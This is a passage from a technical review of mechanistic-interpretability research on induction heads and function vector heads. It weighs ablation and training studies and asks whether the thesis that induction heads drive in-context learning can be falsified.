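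The heads therefore seem to carry a word's meaning in a form that the model can express in different languages. The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads, about the same number at which the ablations best separated translation from nonsense copying. Feucht and colleagues found similar effects of varying strength in Llama-3-8b and for other languages. Their scoring was fairly lenient, since they counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected word or was part of that word.

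Moving the outputs of FV heads had the opposite effect in one case. When the researchers inserted them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the same word but gave it in English. The same method did not switch the output to Italian when they moved the outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, so the contrast between the two kinds of head is less reliable than a single pair of examples would suggest.

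In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest FV head by a large margin, although concept and FV scores correlate weakly across all heads. Removing FV heads damages translation too, which makes sense if a model needs FV heads to identify the task and concept heads to supply the word's meaning.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested the same distinction using the model's weights. They summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and used the result to transform word vectors. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word vector should be Beijing. Accuracy reached 80% with the transformed vectors, compared with 47% with the originals. The token heads' matrices worked better for changes of spelling or grammar, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either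 group of heads worked for plural nouns, since "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to having a component removed. But it covers only what the heads write, not how they find the right word.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

If translation grows out of literal copying, a model that never learns to copy well should also be bad at translation. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a one-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. The model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them, which removed 31.7% of the training signal.

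By the end of training, the model with repeated pairs removed was 66% less accurate on repeated random tokens than an ordinary model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the correct token. The smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop in accuracy. After 5,000 steps, a model that lost the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5% on random repetition, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the model with repeated pairs removed scored 13.3%.

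Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot tasks whose answers the model has to generate rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital. The model trained to copy less averaged 19.5% accuracy over 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some prompts happened to contain the answer among their examples, which helps a model that copies. With those prompts excluded, the model trained to copy less did better, scoring 22.1% compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. It also developed both concept heads and FV heads.

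On translation, it scored 6.1% and the ordinary model 4.3%. Both scores are too low to show much about how a model that translates well works. The main results also come from a single training run of each kind, although two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that concept heads can form only after strong literal copying has developed, even if some of OLMo's concept heads started out as token heads.

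A stricter version of the training, which comes closer to testing fuzzy induction, also left out tokens when a similar pair had appeared earlier. Two pairs counted as similar if each token's embedding pointed in roughly the same direction as its counterpart's. This removed 52.5% of the training signal and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89%. With the answers excluded from the examples, 26 tasks showed a significant difference, and the model trained this way beat the ordinary one on 16 of them. With standard prompts, it lost on 17 of 24. But a French word and its English translation need not have similar embeddings before the model has processed them, so the stricter training may have left much of fuzzy induction intact.

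### Semantic induction heads

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the name further, using "semantic induction head" for a head that attends to one word and promotes another word related to it. For example, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing.

Their relation index measures this. They took pairs of related words and considered only cases where a head attended to the first word at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other. They converted the head's output into probabilities and compared the second word with all the tokens seen so far:

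$$a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p})$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the head's output gives to earlier token $k$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over those tokens. In an invented example, if the output raises "writing" 0.03 above the average, "nice" 0.01 above it and no other token above it, the index for "writing" is 0.75.

Ren and colleagues tested InternLM2-1.8B on 1,000 paragraphs with labelled relations. Some heads had an index of nearly 0.3 for grammatical subjects and objects. When they replaced the second word of every pair with the tenth token of the text, the index stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found between 5 and 15 heads for each.

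The comparison with the tenth token is weak. A verb's object is usually close to the verb, whereas the tenth token could be any distance from it. A head that promoted any word near the one it attended to would beat this baseline without representing grammar. Unrelated words at the same distance from the verb as its object would have made a better comparison.

Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and tracked its heads during training. In some heads, the relation index began to rise at the start, when later tokens became easier to predict than earlier ones. In others, it rose after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, around the time the model began to solve few-shot classification tasks. Ren and colleagues infer that these heads play a "crucial role" in in-context learning. But their evidence is about timing, and because the index rises early in some heads and late in others, the rise in a few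 would coincide with almost any milestone. The later causal experiments by Feucht's and Şahin's groups concern concept heads and FV heads, so they don't test whether the heads that Ren and colleagues identified contribute to in-context learning.

The name has a more basic problem. The relation index averages over all the positions after the two related words, and it doesn't require the current token to match anything earlier in the text. A head can therefore count as a semantic induction head without doing the matching, literal or fuzzy, that defines induction.

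### One ability or two

Fuzzy induction combines two abilities that these experiments test unevenly. A head might match loosely, copy loosely, or do both:

| Head | What it matches | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues' translation head | A word with the same meaning | A translation |
| Olsson and colleagues' pattern-matching head | A line of the same type | The exact label |
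| Feucht and colleagues' concept heads, as tested | The same token | The meaning of a whole word |
| Ren and colleagues' semantic heads | No match required | A related word |

In Feucht and colleagues' concept test, the tokens before the word repeat exactly. In their translation lists, the number 10 appears in both lists, so a model can find the right French word by literal matching. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about copying but much weaker evidence about matching.

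For copying, literal and fuzzy induction are mostly abilities of different heads, at least in the two Llama models. The ablations are the best evidence, because each group of heads is necessary for something that the other can't do. Neither of Olsson and colleagues' explanations fits the typical head, since both imply that a head with one ability should have the other.

Their examples don't contradict the result, because they looked for heads with both abilities, and Feucht and colleagues also found a few. The translation head, which has strong prefix matching and weak copying, may be such a mixed head. If the two abilities separate only after long training, mixed heads may also have been more common in models from 2022, which were typically trained on hundreds of billions of tokens rather than trillions. This is a guess based mainly on Pythia, which differs from the other models in more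 than amount of training.

Fuzzy matching is much less settled. The best example is still the pattern-matching head, but it is a single head, its layer is uncertain, and it hasn't been ablated. The broad thesis is that fuzzy induction uses "the same or similar mechanism" as literal induction, but none of these studies tested whether concept heads do. The experiments show where concept heads attend and what they carry, but they don't trace how an earlier head might supply the keys.

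## How ablation results change with the boundary of the category

To test whether induction heads matter for in-context learning, researchers usually rank a model's heads by prefix-matching score, ablate the highest-scoring ones and measure how much its performance drops. The rankings are nearly the same from study to study, but researchers ablate different numbers of heads and disagree about how to treat heads that also have another role, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

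### Removing the top 1% and 3%

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, report some of the strongest evidence that few-shot learning depends on induction heads. They scored the heads of two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by their attention on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. The top head scored 0.98, and those near the 3% cutoff scored about 0.3. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

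The models had to label short sequences as "Foo" or "Bar" after seeing labelled examples. In one task, "Foo" marked letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as "XHXH". In another, it marked a fruit followed by an animal, such as "grape shark", while "Bar" marked a piece of furniture followed by a profession. When the models had to label "mango shark", the examples did not include pairs like "mango monkey", so they couldn't succeed just by matching a repeated word. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten examples, where guessing would score 50.

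| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% with matching blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Removing the top heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all four rows, but the size of the difference depended on the cut-off. For Llama on word pairs, removing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 3 points and removing the top 3% lowered it by 30. The contrast was just as sharp in a version with four labels and 20 examples, where removing the top 1% of InternLM2-20B's heads lowered accuracy on one set of word pairs from 80.4% to 78.3%, and removing the top 3% lowered it to 54.8%. A researcher who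 removed only the top 1% would have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for this task.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% for telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On hate speech detection, however, removing the top heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

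Crosbie and Shutova call these "behavioural" induction heads and say that only a study of the mechanism could confirm that they are true induction heads. They add that this kind of experiment can't show whether other heads also contribute.

### Removing a single head

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) used the narrowest possible category, removing only the head with the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small models. The models were tested on a synthetic copying task, which is close to the ability the score is meant to detect. Even so, removing the top head did significantly more damage than removing one of 24 random heads in only three of the eight models. In the three GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or absent.

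The top heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98, so they were not weak. The most likely explanation is that other heads in the same models could do the same job. If the category's boundary excludes those heads, the ablation leaves them in place, which can make induction look unimportant even for copying.

Saldaña Ulloa also compared the eight models. Those with a higher top score tended to gain more from context, with a rank correlation of 0.57. This is not statistically significant, since a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 14% of the time with eight models, but it is not evidence that the two are unrelated. All eight top scores were high, so they varied too little to predict much.

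### What the attention knockout blocks

Removing a head takes away everything it does. To test whether the loss of matching caused the damage, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention from each token to tokens that had directly followed "similar" tokens earlier in the prompt. The fifth column of the table shows the results.

"Similar" here means belonging to the same category, and the researchers chose the categories. At "plum", for example, a head could no longer attend to "shark" in "grape shark" or "panda" in "fig panda", because both followed a fruit. The researchers also treated labels, colons and line breaks as categories. Every earlier label followed a colon, so at the colon just before the answer, the head could no longer attend to any of those labels.

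In Llama-3-8B, blocking the matches caused most of the drop in performance that removing the heads caused. Crosbie and Shutova infer that the heads work by a fuzzy version of matching and copying. The attention patterns they inspected fit this interpretation. For example, at "ape", the last part of "grape", the highest-scoring head in Llama attended to tokens that had followed other fruits.

The knockout is weaker evidence for fuzzy matching, however. In the letter tasks, the researchers blocked only matches between labels, colons and line breaks, and accuracy fell by about as much as when they removed the heads. Most of those matches are between identical tokens, such as one colon and another. A head doing literal induction from the final colon would attend to all the earlier labels, both "Foo" and "Bar". The experiment shows that the heads need to read the labels, but not how the model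 picks the right one.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the matches did more damage than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign of how much the heads depend on the pattern. Another possible reason is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head that can't attend to the labels will attend to something else and write information about that instead. This could disrupt later layers more than a neutral average would.

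### Heads that carry the task

Heads other than induction heads also read the labels. Todd and colleagues looked for heads whose output identifies the task for the rest of the model, and the score they devised is now the standard way to find these function vector (FV) heads.

For each task, such as giving the opposite of a word, they averaged a head's output at the end of many correct few-shot prompts. They then took prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they inserted the average into the model as it read a shuffled prompt, and measured how far this raised the probability of the correct answer:

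$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives that answer, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is head $a$'s average output on task $t$. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.09, the score for that prompt is 0.04. A head's final score is the average over many prompts and tasks. The top scores are roughly 0.053 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J and 0.047 in Llama-2-7b.

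Adding up the averages of the top heads gives the function vector itself:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads, ten of them in GPT-J. When Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream on prompts with no examples at all, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. (They counted only questions that the model could answer after ten examples.) The vector for opposites works on words that did not appear in the prompts it came from, so these heads can't just be copying an answer that they have attended to.

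On few-shot prompts, however, the ten heads attend much as an induction head would. All ten attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which are the tokens that followed earlier copies of the text just before the gap. When Todd and colleagues gave the model repeated random tokens, three of the heads had fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.56, 0.49 and 0.31), but several of the others did not show the induction pattern at all.

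A test on few-shot prompts would therefore count more of these heads as induction heads than a test on random tokens would. The knockout result is also harder to interpret, because any FV heads among Crosbie and Shutova's top 3% would also need to read the example labels, so blocking those labels would disable them just as it would disable a head that only matches and copies.

### Sparing the function vector heads

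In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate induction heads from function vector (FV) heads. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

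Four of the models have between 48 and 144 heads, so their top 2% is at most three heads and the overlap can only be zero or at least a third. The zeros are therefore less striking than they seem. In the larger models, an overlap of 5% to 15% is small but still more than the 2% expected from two unrelated rankings.

The two scores are also related. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical top FV head would therefore rank roughly 50th to 100th by induction score. Counting only the top 20 or 30 heads as induction heads would exclude it, but counting the top 10% would include it.

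Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads from each ranking, replacing their outputs with averages, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, but that difference shrank as they removed more heads.

Since a longer list of induction heads contains more FV heads, they repeated the experiment but spared any induction head in the top 2% by FV score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. When they instead removed FV heads and spared those in the top 2% by induction score, accuracy still fell sharply. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on FV heads, and that earlier studies had attributed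 to induction heads the effects of heads that perform both functions. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

This is good evidence that a large model can do without heads that match random tokens but carry little information about the task, as long as it keeps its FV heads. But the exclusion rule also determines whether the effect of removing dual-role heads is attributed to induction heads. Suppose removing the heads that only do induction lowers accuracy by 3 points, removing the dual-role heads lowers it by 20, and these losses add up. The total loss is 23 points if dual-role heads count as induction heads, and 3 if they are spared. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much the model needs all the heads that do induction, while the second measures only how much it needs the heads that do nothing else.

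How the rule treats a head also depends on the two cut-offs. Suppose a head is in the top 2% by FV score and the top 7% by induction score. The researchers keep it when they ablate induction heads but remove it when they ablate FV heads, so the damage from losing it counts only towards the FV heads. They keep a head in the top 2% of both rankings in both experiments, so neither experiment shows what that head contributes.

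Yin and Steinhardt's explanation of the earlier results is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not test Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B or the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. If typical FV heads rank between 50th and 100th by induction score, Crosbie and Shutova's 31 heads would include only a few of them, and for the explanation to hold, those few would have to cause most of the damage. This is possible, since Doan and colleagues found that removing just three heads from Llama-3.1-8B nearly wiped out its ability to recognise similar patterns. Settling the question would require repeating Crosbie and Shutova's experiment while sparing the heads with high FV scores.

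### When the answer is already in the prompt

The tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. In the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, the correct label always appears in the examples, so a model can answer by copying it, which it usually can't do when asked for a country's capital.

Şahin and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to copy less. On three tasks with whole sentences as input, the ordinary model scored 39.2% and the model trained to copy less scored 9.4%. When the researchers chose examples that did not contain the correct answer, the ordinary model fell to 4.7% and the model trained to copy less rose to 18.1%. Nearly all of the ordinary model's advantage on these tasks had come from examples that contained the answer.

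On four linguistic tasks, by contrast, excluding the answer changed almost nothing, and the model trained to copy less did better with or without the exclusion, at about 40% against 30%. The effect of removing induction heads may therefore depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the list of heads, which an average over many tasks would hide.

### The reversed result on token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt measured how the same ablations, with the exclusion rule, affected the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. The pattern reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads can therefore be nearly irrelevant to "in-context learning" or more important than FV heads, depending on which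 measure the term refers to.

In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head did no more harm than ablating random heads. This is surprising, because Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from small models. But their clearest results were for models without MLPs, and they set the output of one head at a time to zero, whereas Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of groups of heads with averages.

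Şahin and colleagues offer an explanation for the reversal. Nearly a third of the tokens in their training text complete a repeated pair. A model that learns to copy will improve at all of those positions, and late positions benefit most because they have more earlier text to copy from. In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly during training, as it had in Olsson and colleagues' models. In the model trained to copy less, it got worse. Yet when the examples did not contain the answer, both models developed few-shot ability at about the same time.

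They then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the model trained to copy less did at least as well. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to mainly reflect the model learning to copy. It still counts as in-context learning by their definition, and induction heads plausibly cause most of it, but it is poor evidence about tasks where the answer is not in the prompt.

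### Heads that change category during training

All of these experiments sort heads by their scores at the end of training, but the scores change during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had early induction scores about as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had high FV scores earlier in training.

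Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, with the model learning the simple mechanism first and some heads later switching to one that works better. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the one-way change from induction to FV heads, although some FV heads never had high induction scores.

The other possibility is that FV heads combine induction with something else. They would still do induction, but their induction scores would fall because their attention now serves several purposes. Yin and Steinhardt see a serious problem with this idea. If induction were essential to what FV heads do, those without high induction scores should matter less, yet removing them badly damages few-shot accuracy.

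This objection is weaker than it looks because many function vector (FV) heads still show some induction behavior. The ablated heads were outside the top 2% by induction score, but many FV heads are in the top 10%. Todd and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the objection, because some FV heads attend like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still form. Şahin and colleagues came close to this test by training a model to copy less. The model still developed FV heads, and removing them lowered its few-shot accuracy. A stage with strong copying heads is therefore unlikely to be necessary for FV heads to form, although ordinary models may still go through one.

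Whether the model had induction heads depends on the definition. Olsson and colleagues' definition would exclude most of the model's ten best prefix-matching heads, because they suppressed the token an induction head would copy. The model had weak induction heads by a score based only on attention, and these could still have developed into its FV heads. The experiment is much better evidence that copying is unnecessary than that matching is unnecessary.

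### Symbolic induction heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the name "symbolic induction heads" to a group of heads that turned out to be largely the same as FV heads. They studied how Llama3-70B learns rules such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. A prompt contains two complete examples and an unfinished one:

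tin oak tin, fig rye fig, yew ash …

The items are random tokens, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. Its accuracy was 95%. Yang and colleagues propose that it solves the task in three stages:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" attend from the third item of each example to the item it repeats. They record whether that item came first or second, but mostly not what it was.
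2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third item of each example. They predict the role of the next item, which here is "same as the first".
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the item with that role in the unfinished example, "yew", and raise its logit.

To find the heads in the middle stage, they used pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The partner of the prompt above is "oak tin tin, rye fig fig, ash yew", where the answer is again "yew" but the rule is ABB. They took one head's output at the end of this second prompt and inserted it into the first. If the head carries the token "yew", nothing should change. If it carries the role "same as the second", the model should now answer "ash". The score is the change in the logit of "ash" relative to that of "yew":

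$$s = \big(f(c^*)[\text{ash}] - f(c^*)[\text{yew}]\big) - \big(f(c)[\text{ash}] - f(c)[\text{yew}]\big)$$

Here $c$ is the first prompt, $c^*$ is the same prompt with the inserted output, and $f$ gives logits. Relatively few heads had high scores. When Yang and colleagues removed them one by one, starting with the highest, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

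Yang and colleagues asked whether symbolic induction heads were ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, the new score hardly correlated with prefix matching on random tokens (0.13) but correlated strongly with the FV score (0.82). They conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are "essentially the same set", and that ordinary induction heads are a separate set.

Both conclusions go a little beyond the correlations. The researchers calculated the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks, and both scores measure the effect of inserting a head's output at the end of a prompt. Some agreement was therefore to be expected, and it might be lower for FV scores based on translation or capital cities. A weak correlation across all heads doesn't rule out a few heads that score high on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on such correlations because most heads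 score low on everything.

Yang and colleagues' ablation shows that symbolic induction heads are necessary for learning an abstract rule from examples. If these heads match FV heads, the result supports opposite conclusions depending on which name is used. Calling them "symbolic induction heads" implies that a kind of induction head is necessary, while calling them "FV heads" supports Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion that few-shot learning depends on something other than induction heads.

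There are reasons both for and against calling FV heads induction heads. Yang and colleagues use "induction" for any prediction of the next item from the sequences seen so far in the prompt, and they suggest that FV heads may work by induction over roles. This resembles the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. But FV heads do poorly as a group on the random-token test, and they don't promote the token they attend to. In the example, they attend to "tin" and "fig", and a retrieval head must still turn their output into "yew".

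*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses the name and describes the same three kinds of head. It reports that small transformers trained from scratch also develop symbol abstraction heads. In those models, however, the symbol abstraction heads worked out the rule, and a rotation of the internal vectors applied it to the unfinished example. A model may therefore be able to solve this kind of task without a separate group of heads to classify as induction heads or FV heads.

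## Whether the broad claim can be proved wrong

No result can refute the broad claim if its defenders can decide, after seeing the result, that function vector (FV) heads count as induction heads. But "induction heads do most in-context learning" can mean at least four different things, and experiments could refute three of them as stated.

### Four versions of the thesis

| Version | Heads said to do most in-context learning | What would refute it |
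|---|---|---|
| Copying | Heads that pass the random-token test, through literal copying | Most of the benefit of context remains when these heads can no longer copy repeated tokens but keep their other functions |
| Same-heads | Heads that pass the random-token test, through anything they do | Most of the benefit remains after the removal of every head that passes |
| Circuit | Heads with the two-step circuit | Most of the benefit comes from heads that find their matches in some other way |
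| Fuzzy | Any heads that do fuzzy induction | Nothing, until someone specifies which matches and copies count |

The copying version is the most demanding. If it is true, the same-heads and fuzzy versions are true as well, since exact copying is the simplest case of fuzzy induction. Evidence against the copying version doesn't count against those two, so a defender could switch to either of them without changing the wording of the thesis.

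Olsson and colleagues support more than one version of the broad claim. They define induction heads by narrow copying, then try to show that "the very same heads" take on a wider role in large models, which they call "analogical sequence copying". This is the same-heads version. But their introduction's thesis concerns circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" as those in two-layer models, which is the circuit version if the mechanism must be the same and closer to the fuzzy version if it only has to be similar.

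If GPT-2 did most of its in-context learning by pointer arithmetic, the circuit version of the claim would be false for that model, but the same-heads version could still be true. Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot results are evidence against the same-heads version in larger models, but only if heads with two roles don't count as induction heads.

A testable version also has to name a stage of training. Olsson and colleagues think their case is stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, because the mechanisms could change later while the token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats. They note that over 75% of the final in-context learning appears in that early window, and that one might "naively" credit all of it to induction heads. (Their rounded figures, a rise from under 0.15 to about 0.4, guarantee only about 63%.)

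### Fuzzy induction as a formula

The 2022 paper describes fuzzy induction in words. One way to write it down is to let the attention from position *i* to position *j* depend on how similar the text up to *i* is to the text before *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp s\big(\varphi(t_{\le i}),\, \psi(t_{<j})\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp s\big(\varphi(t_{\le i}),\, \psi(t_{<k})\big)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, g(t_j)$$

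Here $\varphi$ summarises the text up to the current position, $\psi$ summarises the text before position *j*, and $s$ measures how similar the two summaries are. $g$ maps the token at *j* to the head's output.

Literal induction is one choice of these four functions, in which $\varphi$ picks out the current token, $\psi$ picks out the token just before *j*, $s$ is high when the two tokens are identical and zero otherwise, and $g$ raises the logit of the token at *j*. For translation, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ would represent the meanings of words, and $g$ would raise the logit of a word's translation.

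The formula's one real restriction is that the match depends on the text before *j* and not on the token at *j*. This excludes the one-layer head that attends from "in" to "keep", because that head responds to "keep" whatever came before it. But the restriction is weak in a deep model, because the text before a token is often a good predictor of the token. For example, a name usually follows "Mr", so a head that looks for names would be hard to tell from one that looks for contexts in which names occur.

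If the four functions can be anything, the formula also covers a previous-token head. For example, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ could count the tokens they receive. The text up to position 5 has five tokens, and the text before position 4 has three. If $s$ is high only when the second count is two less than the first, the head always attends to the previous token. No one would call this induction, because the head doesn't compare the contents of the two stretches of text.

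An unrestricted $g$ causes a similar problem. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, and concluded that these were not induction heads. If $g$ can lower a logit as well as raise it, the formula includes these heads.

### An answer that is not in the prompt

Copying has to be defined very broadly to cover the prompt "France: Paris, Japan:". The model should answer "Tokyo". A literal induction head would promote "Paris", because the current token is a colon and "Paris" followed the earlier colon.

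Fuzzy matching can find the right place to look. "Japan:" resembles "France:", since each is a country followed by a colon, so the head attends to "Paris". The difficulty is what it should write. "Tokyo" resembles "Paris" in being a capital, but so does "Rome". If $g$ turns "Paris" into "a capital city", the head promotes all three equally, and another part of the model has to supply the connection with Japan. With invented numbers, the logits might rise as follows:

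| Possible answer | From the head ("a capital") | From elsewhere ("to do with Japan") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Kyoto | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The model gets the right answer, but the head could not have chosen it alone. Copying a category also fails for many other tasks. In "hot: cold, big:", the answer is "small", and no obvious category contains both "cold" and "small" but leaves out "large". The two pairs share the relation "opposite of". To explain both prompts the same way, we would have to say that the head copies a relation ("opposite of" or "capital of") and that a later component applies it to the new word.

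The formula doesn't allow for this, because $g$ receives only the token at *j*. "Paris" alone doesn't show whether the relation is "capital of" or "city in". Identifying the relation requires both "France" and "Paris", and often further examples, so $g$ would also need to receive the earlier text. The relation also doesn't resemble "Tokyo" in the way that a French word resembles its English translation. In the original notation, B\* ≈ B would then mean that each answer is related to its question in the same way, rather than that the two answers are similar.

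Extending "analogical" copying to include copying a relation is reasonable, but it makes FV heads, which carry a representation of the task, count as fuzzy induction heads. If researchers remove every head that passes the random-token test and the model still answers "Tokyo", a defender of the fuzzy version can say that the remaining heads do fuzzy induction. If the model fails, the defender can say that the removed heads were doing the induction.

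### The charge against the fuzzy version

This example suggests a general objection. It follows from the published definitions and does not come from a particular critic:

1. Only attention heads move information between positions, so all in-context learning depends on attention heads.
2. A head attends most where its query and key agree, so the contexts it attends to are always "similar" in the space of its own queries and keys.
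3. The thesis requires similarity "in some space" but doesn't say which space, so the head's own space is acceptable. The same freedom applies to the similarity between what the head reads and what it promotes.
4. Almost any head that contributes to in-context learning therefore does fuzzy induction.

It follows that heads doing fuzzy induction do most in-context learning, whatever an experiment finds.

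The first premise is a fact about the architecture. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about attention-only models, where the only other route to the logits depends on the current token alone. In models with MLPs, the MLPs may do much of the computation, but a head must still bring them information from earlier tokens. The second premise is close to a definition, but it ignores heads whose keys depend only on the attended token, so the conclusion covers "almost" any head.

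A defender should contest the third premise. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the similarity might come from representations built by earlier layers, so they presumably didn't mean that a head's own attention could define similarity. The charge is therefore unfair to what they seem to have meant, but it succeeds against the wording of the thesis, which would let someone choose a new space after an experiment had failed.

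The way Olsson and colleagues treat other people's results also suggests that they had something narrower in mind. O'Connor and Andreas found that word order in the context matters, which Olsson and colleagues count in favour of their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas also found that removing every word except the nouns could improve predictions. Olsson and colleagues say this "seems inconsistent" with the hypothesis, though they add that the effect was small and appeared only in models retrained on the altered text. Under an unrestricted fuzzy version, neither result would count for or against the hypothesis, because $\psi$ could be chosen to fit either one. It could record the order of words, in which case shuffling them would make predictions worse, or only which nouns have appeared, in which case deleting the other words would do no harm.

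The choice of version also affects the implications for AI safety. Some researchers worry that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimization, where a model develops its own optimisation algorithm. Olsson and colleagues reply that induction heads seem to be the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models, and that they saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers. If in-context learning is mostly literal copying, it is unlikely to involve an internal optimiser. But a model that weights earlier examples by a learned measure of similarity could be running a learning algorithm, so the fuzzy version is much less reassuring.

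### What the 2022 paper offers in reply

Olsson and colleagues fixed a strict test before they looked for abstract behaviour. Their translating and pattern-matching heads also had to copy random tokens, which is why they deny "a blurring of the definition". They kept to the test even when it was inconvenient. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing one head had an effect similar to undoing the changes that came with induction heads. That head failed the test, so they listed it as unexplained rather than as an induction head. They also reported that, in a six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head affected in-context learning in the opposite direction from the others.

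This reply defends the copying and same-heads versions, because it settles which heads count before anyone measures what they contribute. It doesn't defend the fuzzy version, which has no test for deciding in advance which heads count. It supports the circuit version only indirectly, through the agreement between scores and weights in small models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also names what it calls the "most compelling alternative": in large models, heads that combine across layers for purposes other than induction could collectively contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

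A thesis with a genuine rival has content, but testing it requires a way to tell the two apart. The random-token test can do this for the copying and same-heads versions, and an analysis of the connections between heads could do it for the circuit version. An unrestricted fuzzy version has no rival, because any head that uses another head's output to decide which earlier contexts are relevant would count as doing fuzzy induction. Such heads would then be evidence for the thesis instead of against it.

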